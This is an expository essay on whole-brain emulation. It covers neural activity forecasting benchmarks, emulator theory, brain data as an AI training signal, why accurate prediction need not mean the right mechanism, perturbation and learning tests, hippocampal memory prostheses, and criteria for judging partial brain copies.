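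*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an average test error of about 0.027 for a video model, the best of the original entries with 4 frames of input. Because errors shrink whenever the brain is quiet, that number means little alone, so Lueckmann and colleagues included two baselines that require no training. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other, a lookup table, gives the neuron's average response at the same point in the stimulus cycle. The trained models mostly beat both. But when they had only 4 frames of input and had to predict half a minute ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup table. On TAXIS, the video model had an advantage only for the next frame.

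The most important result for classifying these models is that a model can forecast well while treating each neuron separately. With 256 frames of input, a simple model that forecasts each neuron from its own past did about as well as models that took the whole brain's activity as input. Immer and colleagues also trained their video model on data in which they had randomly swapped the activity of different cells. The error rose by only about 2 percent, from 0.0267 to 0.0272, though the increase is statistically clear, so the arrangement of neurons does help. A model that predicts each neuron without reference to any other contains no circuit, so it cannot be a copy of the brain's circuit, however well it scores.

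Training the model on eight other fish first didn't reduce its error, which was 0.02591 with them and 0.02573 without. About 14 percent more data from the fish being modeled reduced it to 0.02534. Immer and colleagues suspect that signal and noise levels differ too much between animals. The mouse model may have avoided this problem because it fits separate parts to each animal. If the fish result held for people, copying one person would depend on long recordings of that person, which are the hardest data to get.

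Scores have improved since, partly because AI systems now write the forecasting programs. *Aster* (2026) reports that one such system matched the best human-designed model's next-frame error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing. The system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025) had already reached 0.0176. These systems repeatedly rewrite a program and favour the versions that score well, so a falling error is weak evidence that the models are becoming more like the fish. Scores also cannot be compared across datasets. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02, but for estimated spike probabilities in different recordings.

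The ZAPBench models are all simulations, much as a weather forecast is a simulation of the weather. They could become more than simulations once researchers can combine the recordings with a wiring map of the same fish, which they had not released as of early 2026.

### Emulator theory and "lo-fi" uploading

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that prediction could be enough to reproduce an animal, including its conscious experience. Neuroscientists usually look for the mechanisms that turn neural activity into behaviour. Mitelut would replace them with black-box networks trained on data:

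- *w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1))*
- *behaviour = E_b(w(t))*
- *reported conscious state = E_c(w(t))*

Here *w* is the recorded activity, divided into parcels that can be as small as a neuron or as large as a brain region, and *s* is the sensory input. *R*, *E_b* and *E_c* are learned. Mitelut expects such "emulators" to become more accurate with more data and smaller parcels. With enough data and small enough parcels, he claims, they could have the animal's conscious states and not just predict them, even if nobody could explain how.

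His main argument is that it doesn't matter what causes a sequence of neural states, as long as the sequence occurs. Surgeons who electrically stimulate the brains of awake patients can produce emotions, images and the desire to act. Researchers have triggered perceptions in mice with light. In both cases, the experience or behaviour still follows when an artificial cause replaces the natural one.

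Mitelut also thinks ordinary laboratories could collect enough data. Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens. If each parcel at each millisecond counts as one token, 15 rodents recorded at 128 sites for two years would yield about 100 trillion tokens. He estimates that GPT-4's training data was of similar size.

Several related proposals are called "lo-fi" emulation. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, defines lo-fi approaches as whole-brain models based on partial data, animal models or other advanced technology, unlike "hi-fi" models, which are built fully or almost fully from biology. At that workshop, Aurelia Song of Nectome suggested training a video model on fMRI scans, which measure blood flow rather than the activity of individual neurons, and possibly combining it with a connectome. Patrick Mineault estimated that a million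 hours of neural data would correspond to about a trillion tokens, but his main aim was to speed up neuroscience with virtual experiments. Mitelut presented his rodent project and, in a separate talk, *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, described lo-fi emulation as a possibly quicker route to mind uploading than recording every neuron.

A model trained on neural recordings would be an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however its builders had made it, if the recordings captured every variable that matters and the model predicted the next state correctly from every state the brain could enter, under every input. *R* would then be the same function as the brain's own dynamics. Mitelut seems to rely on something like this when he says that accurate emulators implicitly capture the brain's causal pathways, but his proposed data fall far short of those conditions.

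A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so each of 128 sites would stand for about half a million of them. Two brain states could look identical at all 128 sites and still lead to different behaviour. The 100 trillion tokens also overstate the information available, since a signal sampled every millisecond mostly repeats from one sample to the next. Training on 15 rodents also gives a blend of them, unless part of the model is fitted separately to each animal.

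Better sensors would fix some of this, but recordings contain only the states the animal entered. A memory that stays inactive for the whole two years leaves little or no trace in the data, so the model's output about it would be made up, as with the language model trained on a diary. Even for states that appear in the data, a model can predict accurately with the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) shows this with a simulated fish.

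The stimulation experiments show that the starting cause of brain activity can vary, but not that a predictor could replace the patient's own circuits. The surgeon's current starts the activity, but what follows runs through those circuits, and Mitelut himself thinks the current very likely engages specific ones.

In his talk, Mitelut proposes a kind of Turing test that would judge a model by how accurately it reproduces an animal's natural behaviour. A model that passed would be an impressive and probably useful simulation. Mitelut calls his models emulators, but they are simulations, because he deliberately drops the requirement that the model share the brain's mechanism. A video model of someone's fMRI scans is also a simulation. The mouse and zebrafish results don't support the claim that an accurate predictor would be conscious, since they only measure how well models predict neural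 activity.

### Brain data as an extra signal

Donoso wants to use brain data to improve ordinary AI rather than to copy a brain. He writes *B(t)* for a person's brain activity, *A(t)* for their observable actions, such as writing and speaking, and *B\*(t)* for whatever a scanner can measure of *B(t)*. Today's large language models learn from *A(t)*. Donoso hypothesizes that *B\*(t)* contains useful information about thinking that never shows up in *A(t)*, and that adding it to the usual training data would improve the models.

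He sorts the weaknesses he hopes to fix into four groups:

- **Perception:** small changes to an image or an unfamiliar context can mislead a model.
- **Valuation:** models match human preferences imperfectly, partly because developers train them on ratings, which capture only some of what people value.
- **Execution:** models struggle to plan and reason on unfamiliar tasks.
- **Integration:** their grasp of concepts is shallow, and they state plausible falsehoods.

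Because brain scans are scarce and expensive, Donoso would save them for the most valuable steps of training. He proposes two methods. "Reinforcement learning from human brain" is named after the existing method of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. "Chain of thought from human brain" is named after the technique of having a model reason step by step, which developers guide with written examples of human reasoning.

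The paper is theoretical, and Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, reports no trained model of this kind. He cites earlier experiments in which brain data improved smaller systems for tasks such as image recognition and robotic movement, but calls the approach largely unexplored for higher-level thinking. Mineault and colleagues likewise describe many proposals in this area as embryonic.

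The hypothesis could fail even if people's thoughts contain far more than their writing does. Scanners blur the activity of many neurons together, and text may be a cheaper source of whatever information remains. A fair test would compare three versions of one model: one trained with the real scans, one trained with the same scans assigned to the wrong inputs, and one trained with extra text or ratings of equal cost instead. If the version with real scans did no better than the one with mismatched scans, any improvement would have come from the extra training rather than from information about the brain.

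Even if it worked, the result would still be AI rather than a brain emulation. Its architecture and most of its training data would be the same as before, and a brain-match term rewards a model for resembling the signals the scanner recorded, without adding the circuits that produced them. Donoso similarly describes today's general-purpose models as simulating an idealised form of human cognition rather than any particular brain, and he intends brain data to complement their usual training, not replace it. Mineault and colleagues also distinguish simulating brains from improving AI. They list "embodied digital twins", which are trained on neural activity and behaviour and placed in virtual bodies, as an attempt at simulation, and fine-tuning on brain data as a way to make AI more robust and better at doing what people mean.

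Whether to call the resulting model neuromorphic AI depends on how much the brain data changed it. A language model with a small *λ* and slightly better scores is de novo AI with a brain-derived adjustment. If brain data came to shape most of a model's values and planning, the neuromorphic label would begin to fit, provided the model did not copy a particular person.

### Centaur, a model of human choices without brain data

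Centaur is a useful comparison because its training data contain no neural recordings (*B\*(t)* in Donoso's notation). In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on the choices people made in psychology experiments (*A(t)*).

The title promises both to predict cognition and to capture it, but success at one doesn't guarantee the other. In an experiment where people repeatedly choose between two buttons that sometimes pay out, many will go back to whichever button has just paid. A model can learn that pattern from the sequence of presses and payouts without containing anything like the expectation or disappointment that drives a person. Its predictions would be right while the pattern held, but might go wrong if a change to the experiment affected people's reasons for choosing but not their recent presses.

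Centaur is therefore a simulation of human behaviour and, as a technology, de novo AI rather than a brain-derived system. The mouse model is brain-derived, even though it cannot make decisions. So a system can behave more like a person than another system does and still take less from any brain. Comparing Centaur's internal activity with brain scans after training wouldn't change its classification, because the comparison adds nothing from the brain to the model.

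## Testing whether a model works for the same reasons as the brain

A model can predict a brain's activity perfectly and still have the causes wrong. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* both feed a third neuron, whose true output is *3a + b*. A modeller records all three, but *a* and *b* happen to be equally active in every recording, and the fitted model is *4b*. When *a = b = 1*, the brain and the model both output 4. If the modeller then silences *a*, the brain's output falls to 1 but the model's stays at 4.

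Longer recordings would not have helped. In a model of the form *pa + qb*, whenever *a = b*, every pair of weights with *p + q = 4* fits the data as well as the true pair. One such pair gives *−2a + 6b*, in which *a* inhibits a cell that it really excites.

Real neurons are rarely perfectly correlated, and small differences between *a* and *b* carry a little information about the weights. If the two neurons vary equally strongly and have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent recordings needed to tell *p* from *q* is proportional to 1/(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.99, the modeller needs 100 times as many recordings as for uncorrelated neurons. Even this estimate assumes that the modeller chose the right form of equation and only has to find the weights.

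### Wrong wiring from good recordings

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, Das and Fiete examined what happens when the equation is wrong. They applied inference algorithms to large volumes of activity data from every neuron in strongly recurrent circuits, where cells feed back on one another. The algorithms tended to infer connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was strongly correlated.

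If neurons *a* and *b* fire together because *c* drives them both, a good statistical model can "explain away" their correlation by taking *c* into account, so it doesn't infer a link between them. But when the model's equations differ from the circuit's, some of the correlation remains unexplained, and the algorithm infers a connection that doesn't exist. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls this mismatch inevitable in the real world, because no statistical model has exactly the same dynamics as a brain.

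According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the bias persists even with unlimited data from every neuron. So whole-brain recordings, which researchers still lack, would not by themselves yield a correct wiring diagram. Das and Fiete suggest disturbing the network before measuring it, either with strong noise or with an input that suppresses much of the activity. This disrupts the neurons' usual correlations, much as silencing *a* does in the toy case.

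Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, built something close to a realistic version of the toy case. They simulated two circuits, each with two brain areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. In the feedforward circuit, A drives B and nothing returns. In the feedback circuit, B also drives A. The researchers tuned the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both, and so that both areas responded to a stimulus on about half the trials. They then recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half of them to fit two kinds of network:

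- a generic network of smooth units, free to connect in any way, which is probably the most common choice in the field;
- a biologically constrained network of spiking units, in which each unit either excites or inhibits, inhibition stays within one area, and training discourages connections between areas.

Neither network received information about whether the original circuit had feedback. On the 1,000 trials left out of training, the generic network fitted the feedforward circuit slightly better. The distance between its trials and the circuit's was 0.16, against 0.19 for the constrained network. Sourmpis and colleagues then simulated switching area B on or off with light, without retraining either network. The generic network's distance rose to 1.15, while the constrained network's rose only to 0.25.

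Silencing B should have no effect on A in the feedforward circuit, because B has no connections to A. In the generic network, silencing B made A respond on every trial. Across both circuits and both kinds of perturbation, the generic network's predictions of the change in response rate were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The generic network had scored better on ordinary trials, so choosing a model by those scores would have meant choosing the wrong one. The same reversal appeared with recordings from mice, where the generic network scored better before the perturbation and worse after it.

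Adding biological detail didn't always help. The fixed sign of each unit's connections and the short reach of inhibition were the constraints that mattered most. Replacing the spiking units with smooth ones made little difference on the feedforward circuit (0.19 against 0.25, within the margin of error), though it may have hurt results on the feedback circuit. So a judge should not give a model credit for spikes just because brains have them.

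### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Knowing which neurons connect removes only some of this ambiguity. In the toy case, a wiring map showing that both *a* and *b* reach the third neuron would rule out *4b* but not *2a + 2b*.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how large this remaining freedom can be, using a model of a small circuit that generates a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. The model has three cells, each representing a group of real neurons, and seven synapses. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits. The synapse strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance.

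About 4 million of these, or 20 percent, produced bursts of activity in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 percent. Among them, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from the LP cell to the PY cell, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too.

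Requiring a closer match still left many different circuits. Prinz and colleagues chose three successful circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, in which most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

The researchers themselves call the model only "semi-realistic". In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can show that real circuits vary this much from animal to animal. The answer matters for biology, but even if every lobster uses the same circuit, a modeller who sees only the rhythm cannot tell which of hundreds of circuits produced it. Prinz and colleagues suggest that modellers could rule out some candidates by also requiring the right behaviour under neuromodulators, which is in effect a perturbation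 test.

If animals do vary, filling gaps with species averages is risky. Prinz and colleagues expect a circuit's output to depend on correlated values of several conductances, and averaging each conductance separately can destroy the correlation. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two conductances is 4. One animal has conductances of 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both circuits work. A circuit built from their averages has conductances of 2.5 and 2.5, so the product is 6.25 and the circuit fails.

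*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, a follow-up study, started from 100 versions of the lobster model with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties, which suggests that guessing the electrical properties is riskier than guessing the synapses. That is a difficulty for models built from connectomes, because a connectome contains much more information about synapses than about the electrical properties of cells. The finding comes from one small rhythmic circuit, though, and may not carry over to others.

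Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied what a connectome leaves undetermined. According to the summary of this theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different dynamics, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which is right. A few neurons can be enough because neurons in a known network constrain one another, so a model that matches the recorded ones can be wrong about the others in fewer ways. This is encouraging for animals whose brains researchers can both record and map, but the wiring diagram has to be accurate and should come from the same individual as the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that pair the two as exceptionally rare.

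The same difficulty appears inside a single neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how channels in a cell's membrane open and close to produce a spike. Experimenters can measure the injected current and the voltage, but the state of the channels is hidden. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested whether models trained on current and voltage recover the hidden states and the rules by which those states change. For the models it tested, it concludes that recovering the states does not prove that a model has the right mechanism. A model can therefore contain the right information without being an emulation.

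### What perturbations can and cannot settle

Perturbation tests expose models like *4b* because they create situations that never occur in ordinary recordings. The tests that used light-activated neurons to check the fly brain model were perturbation tests. Their simplest limitation is redundancy. Suppose a neuron's output is the larger of *a* and *b*, its inputs from two cells, and both equal 1. Silencing either cell alone leaves the output at 1, so an experimenter might conclude that neither cell matters, even though silencing both would bring the output to zero.

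Small effects make these tests difficult in practice. In the feedback circuit that Sourmpis and colleagues simulated, silencing B changed A's response rate by 3 percentage points. With a response rate near 50 percent, an experiment needs more than 4,000 trials in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small at the usual 5 percent significance level. The effect is also smaller than the constrained network's average error of 7 points, so a model could score far better than its rivals on a perturbation test and still be wrong about whether a connection exists.

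The most ambitious remedy is to perturb every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to do this in the worm *C. elegans*, controlling cells with light and recording the results to work out each neuron's input-output relationships. They use "effectome" for a map of how strongly each neuron influences every other, as distinct from a map of which neurons touch.

The worm C. elegans is a sensible place to start because it has only 302 neurons. Stimulating each neuron in turn and recording all the others covers about 91,000 ordered pairs. But testing pairs is not enough, because neurons can be redundant. If each neuron can be on or off, there are about 10⁹¹ combinations, too many for any experiment to test.

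The wiring map, or connectome, makes the problem smaller. If a neuron receives input from only ten others, it has 1,024 on-off combinations to test, which is feasible. With 20 inputs the number passes a million, and many human neurons have thousands. Real neurons also respond to the timing and strength of their inputs and to the neuromodulators present, so even a complete on-off table would not fully describe a neuron's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using the connectome as a guide to which perturbations to run.

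### Inferring strength from structure

Researchers cannot perturb every neuron in a living mammal, so they hope to infer some of the missing values from the anatomy. In the toy case, suppose the microscope showed that *a*'s synapse was three times the size of *b*'s. If size reliably indicates strength, that difference would favour *3a + b* without any need to silence *a* or *b*.

The main evidence comes from Holler and colleagues (2021), who combined electrical recordings in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex (the area that handles touch) with electron microscopy. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues call the work a landmark and propose extending the approach. Researchers would learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where they can record, perturb and map the same brain, then use that relationship to estimate functional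 values for larger brains.

Besides the strength of each synapse, a model needs the rule by which the synapse changes with experience, and that rule can't be inferred from the synapse's size. The cells' own electrical properties, which seem to matter so much in the lobster circuit, would need a separate method, perhaps based on the proteins in each cell. A relationship between size and strength found in one region of mouse cortex also has to be checked again before anyone relies on it in a human hippocampus.

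Even partial structural information can help a model recover the true mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues tested this in their simulated zebrafish, where the mechanism was known. A program searched for models that predicted the activity of the fish's neurons. Without structural information, its best model largely missed the real influence of one group of cells on another and compensated with spurious connections inside the receiving group. When the program had a map showing which cells connected but not how strongly, its best model recovered both the signs and the pattern of strengths of the connections.

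The researchers also drove both models into an extreme state and observed how they settled. The unconstrained model oscillated in a way the simulated fish did not, while the model with the map stayed close to the true path. This result is encouraging, but the map had no errors, and any map of a real fish will have some.

### Matching for seconds and matching for years

A model could pass every test described so far and still be unable to learn. Over a few seconds, behaviour depends mostly on activity passing through existing connections, so a model with frozen connections might match a person for about 30 seconds. Discussions of emulation sometimes call this a "30-second human". It could answer questions and describe its childhood, because the copied connections hold its old memories. If a visitor told it her name, it could use the name for as long as ongoing activity carried it, but ten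 minutes later it would not know who she was. Written notes would help it with facts, but it could not learn a skill or grow fond of anyone.

The thirty-second figure is illustrative. Nobody has built such a model of a person, and it would probably fail gradually, because synapses change on several timescales at once. A high score over seconds is almost no evidence of accuracy over days. Zanichelli and colleagues rate separately how a model's connections change and how long its learning lasts, with steps for seconds, days and years. Schons likewise treats time horizon and memory as part of behavioural accuracy, which he keeps separate from biological accuracy.

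Builders can add a learning rule to get past the 30 seconds, but if they don't know the brain's own rule they have to substitute another. A substitute can look right for a while. Suppose that each time two neurons fire together, the synapse between them grows by 0.01 × (1 − *w*), where *w* is its present strength, so that growth slows as *w* approaches 1. The builders have only short recordings and assume a constant increase of 0.01. Starting from zero, the strengths develop like this:

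| Times the neurons fire together | Strength in the brain | Strength in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 3.00 |

After ten pairings the difference is under 5 percent, which experimental noise could easily hide. After 300, the model's synapse is three times too strong. In a complete brain model the errors would also compound, because a changed connection alters what the model does, which alters what happens to it and therefore what it learns next. The model could begin as a close copy of someone and slowly become something else, which is one reason gap-filling reduces safety as well as accuracy.

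Testing only the final skill can't show whether a model learns the way the brain does, because very different learning rules can reach the same level of performance. A more informative test gives the brain and the model the same training and compares how they learn, including their early mistakes, what carries over to a new task, and how quickly each forgets. This test is slow because a person needs a year to gain a year of experience, even if software might run through it in a week.

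### How close is close enough

Even a perfect copy would fail a test that required the same spikes at the same moments, because a person who hears the same question twice doesn't produce identical brain activity both times. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard allows differences no larger than the brain's own noise, but a tester still has to decide what to compare with what.

Comparing averages is too lenient a test, because a model can match a circuit's average response without behaving like the circuit on any trial. In the circuits that Sourmpis and colleagues built, area A responded strongly on about half the trials and stayed quiet on the rest. A model that gave a half-strength response on every trial would have the same average. Sourmpis and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of single trials in the model with the distribution in the circuit.

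It also matters whether the limits come from variation across a population or within one individual. The 99 lobsters had an average cycle of 1.51 seconds, and Prinz and colleagues accepted anything from 0.95 to 2.07. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a circuit works like a lobster's. But if one lobster's cycle always stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds, a model of it with a cycle of 1.0 seconds would pass this test without matching that lobster. Similarly, a supposed copy of a person could behave within the normal human range without resembling that person.

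The fair standard is therefore the individual's own range of variation. Let *P₁* and *P₂* be the distributions of one person's responses in two sessions. Let *M* be the distribution of the model's responses to the same situations, *Q* that of another person, and *d* a measure of the distance between distributions. A faithful model should satisfy, within the uncertainty of the measurements:

- *d(M, P₁) ≤ d(P₂, P₁)*
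- *d(M, P₁) < d(Q, P₁)*

The model's responses should match the person's about as closely as the person's own responses match from one day to another, and more closely than other people's do. The test should use responses that distinguish the person from others, because if a person's answers vary so widely that they overlap with everyone else's, almost any model will pass. To measure noise, the sessions should also be close together, because over months the person changes through learning.

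Over long periods, a tester can check whether similar experiences change the model and the person by a similar amount and in similar ways. The tester can't require the model to become what the person would have become, because even two exact copies of someone would diverge if they led different lives.

### The tests in order

The following order runs from the easiest requirement to the most demanding. A failure at an early step usually makes the later ones pointless.

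1. **Familiar situations.** The model has to predict activity and behaviour that the builders kept out of training. If it fails, it is not even a good simulation. In humans, testers can check behaviour easily but neural activity only in outline. Schons puts the share of human neurons recorded at single-cell resolution at roughly zero, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that such recordings come from clinical settings and very small volumes.

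2. **Unfamiliar situations.** A model that does well on ordinary inputs and badly on new ones has probably learned regularities of its training data. New situations sometimes separate causes that usually occur together, so this is a mild, indirect form of perturbation. It is also the most practical demanding test in humans, because it needs nothing more than new questions or tasks.

3. **Anatomy.** The connections and strengths in the model should agree with measurements that the builders did not use to fit it. A mismatch means that the fitting process invented wiring or misjudged its strength. In humans this is possible only in tissue from surgery or after death, and so far only for small pieces.

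4. **Perturbation.** Testers silence or stimulate the same cells in the brain and the model, alone and in combination. A model that passed the earlier tests and fails here gets its answers for the wrong reasons. Switching chosen neurons on and off with light requires genetically modifying them, which rules out a systematic version in people. Some patients have electrodes implanted in their brains, and researchers can stimulate through those. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) includes a human study of this type. On each trial it discards the signals from the stimulated sites, because the stimulation saturates them, so the tissue that receives the current directly is also the tissue nobody can observe. Its mathematical guarantee recovers the hidden states only up to a linear transformation and a shift, and it requires data without stimulation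 as well. Tests like this can check how one site influences others, but not whether individual synapses are right.

5. **Learning over time.** A model that matches at first and then forgets everything has no lasting learning. If it learns but drifts away from the original's pattern, its learning rule is probably wrong, though small errors elsewhere can also build up. Researchers can follow human learning for as long as people are willing to take part, but they cannot watch the synapses change throughout a living human brain.

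6. **The individual's own range.** A model that learns and behaves like a human but falls outside one person's range is a model of people in general. This test is feasible for human behaviour, provided that researchers measure the person repeatedly. They would have to do so early, because imaging a connectome at synaptic resolution requires a dead brain. Every measurement that needs the living original, including any perturbation, has to be finished before the scan that makes the copy possible.

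## Judging a blend of copied and machine-learned parts

A future human emulation would probably copy some parts of the brain more accurately than others. Its builders might copy most of the brain well and train a network to supply what the scan missed. Whether the result would still be a human mind depends on which parts they trained, what data they used and what "human mind" means. Medicine already has a small working example of such a blend.

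### A learned model of the patient's own hippocampus

People need a brain structure called the hippocampus to form new memories of events. Part of its processing runs from an area called CA3 to a neighbouring area called CA1. Hampson, Song and colleagues fitted a model of this step to recordings from patients, then used the model to stimulate the same patients' brains (*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, 2018). The eight patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*, 2018).

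In the first session, each patient saw an image, waited while the screen was blank, and picked the image out of four or five. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from the trials the patient got right. In a later session, the model received CA3 activity as it happened and predicted the CA1 activity that would accompany a correct answer. While the patient was looking at the image, the electrodes delivered pulses to CA1 in the predicted pattern.

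*Memory Prosthesis*, a review, describes how an earlier version of the model worked in rats. In simplified form, each CA1 cell has an internal variable

*w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)*

and fires when *w* reaches a threshold. Here *u* is the effect of incoming CA3 spikes, *a* is the after-effect of the cell's own recent firing and *ε* is noise. The layout resembles a neuron's, but the model learns *u* and *a* from recordings and uses no wiring diagram.

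With stimulation, patients did 37 percent better on the short task and 35 percent better at recognising images they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These are relative gains, so a patient who scored 60 percent unaided on the short task would score about 82 percent with stimulation. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that no confidence interval was reported for the result and warns against generalising from such small trials.

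Later trials were larger, but their results were less clear. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients. Those with no history of head injury got 81 percent of recognition trials right with model-based stimulation, 71 percent with none and 72 percent with a random or mismatched pattern. The researchers conclude that patients with past brain injuries benefited more, but in their combined figures every group improved by about 15 percent. They also left out pictures of buildings because one version of the stimulation always made memory for them worse, so their averages look somewhat better than they should.

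Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, came closer to writing particular content into memory. They used each patient's recordings to calculate a fixed pattern of pulses for each of five categories (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). Across 14 patients, they could test 67 combinations of patient and category. The matching pattern significantly improved memory in nine combinations and worsened it in five. A pattern for the wrong category improved memory in seven and worsened it in nine, so the patterns were not very specific to their categories. Results were better in the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. But each comparison rested on six or seven trials with the matching pattern, so it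 had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

A patient using this device is still a human being. Her own brain does nearly all the processing and would keep working if someone switched the device off. Hampson said the device boosts the patient's natural memory rather than replacing it. The model is also tiny. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (She, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from an average of 30 neurons per patient, out of the millions in the hippocampus.

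In rats, though, the device has worked as a replacement. Animals with a damaged link between CA3 and CA1 succeeded on more than 90 percent of memory trials with the chip and fewer than 50 percent without it. Roeder and colleagues argue that a true memory prosthesis for people would also have to replace the output of damaged regions. As such parts took over more of a person's thinking, it would become less obvious that her own brain was still doing it.

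A replacement would also need upkeep. Mo and colleagues recommend recalibrating these models every two to four weeks, using at least 100 successful memory trials each time. Some of the drift that makes this necessary comes from the electrodes, which an emulation wouldn't have, but some comes from changes in the brain. Someone who existed only as an emulation would have no living brain to recalibrate against.

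### Building a whole brain from learned modules

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, extends modular replacement to the whole brain in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. Brain data usually come in fragments. One mouse supplies recordings of single neurons, another an EEG (a measurement of the brain's overall electrical activity) and a third a few slices of connectome. Some regions have hardly any detailed data from any animal. Gwern would therefore give each region its own learned module and train all the modules together.

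The modules would share one network, which can be written as

*x̂ = f(i, m, s)*

where *i* identifies a measurement, *m* the brain region and *s* the individual, and *x̂* is the predicted value. Training would reduce the errors on each region's own data and also on measurements of the whole brain or person, such as EEG, brain scans and even IQ or personality scores. The modules would pass summaries of their state to one another, and training would adjust the connections between them until the whole produced the right overall signals.

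Whenever a scan or biological simulation of a region became good enough, the builders would swap it in and use the learned modules to connect the parts. To copy a particular person, they would first train on as many people as possible, then add data about that person and scan the brain regions likely to be most informative, for as long as the budget allowed. Gwern calls the results "few-shot minds", after AI models that learn a new task from a few examples.

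Nobody has built such a system, and Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how the training on whole-brain signals would work. The lobster simulations give a reason to doubt that it would, since many different circuits could produce the same EEG. If the builders have no data for region *m* of person *s*, the network has to rely on data from other people's brains, and its output could be normal for a human but wrong for that person.

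Gwern's defence is that human brains are very alike. On this view, individuals differ by a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history". Gwern also argues that a person's identity survives large changes to most of the brain but is very sensitive to damage in a few regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. If that's right, copying very little could be enough, provided builders chose the right parts.

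### Why a percentage of the brain means little

The share of neurons copied is a poor measure of how much of a person a blend preserves. The cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement but also contributes to thought, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A company that copied only the cerebellum could truthfully claim to have copied 80 percent of a human brain's neurons, but the copy would preserve almost nothing of the person. It would have no childhood memories, sight or desires. The cerebral cortex, which holds much more of what people mean by a person, has about 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent.

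Brain regions outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum, including the brainstem and the hypothalamus, hold roughly 1 percent of the brain's neurons. The brainstem keeps the cortex awake, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst and responses to threat. A copy with the other 99 percent of the neurons could therefore lack wakefulness and most innate drives.

Counting information instead of neurons doesn't help. Gwern estimates that a brain holds gigabytes of information and that a person's distinctive history takes up only megabytes. If the figures were 5 gigabytes and 5 megabytes, a model could get 99.9 percent of the information right and still miss everything that distinguished the person from others. These numbers are loose guesses, but any measure that counts what all humans share will have this problem.

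One could try to weight each region by its importance and calculate

*S = Σₖ wₖcₖ*

where *cₖ* is how faithfully the builders copied region *k* and *wₖ* is its weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and to do that they must already have decided what makes something a human mind. A sum also lets an excellent cortex compensate for a missing brainstem, which would not work in a brain.

### Four criteria

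A better approach is to state what the blend is supposed to preserve. There are four main candidates:

- causal descent, which requires the system to have its features because a particular person's brain had them;
- same mechanism, which requires it to work internally as a human brain does;
- psychological resemblance, which requires it to have a particular person's memories, character and abilities;
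- human innate drives, which the system must share with people in general.

Of the criteria, causal descent and psychological resemblance mostly concern whether the system is a particular person, while mechanism and drives mostly concern whether it has a human kind of mind. A system can therefore closely resemble a particular person without having a human kind of mind, or be recognisably human without being anyone in particular.

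No single criterion is enough to judge a blend. A diary descends causally from a person but isn't a mind. Even perfect resemblance doesn't guarantee identity. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who is identical to him down to the molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Human-like drives aren't enough either, because engineers could give an otherwise alien AI a convincing version of hunger or loneliness.

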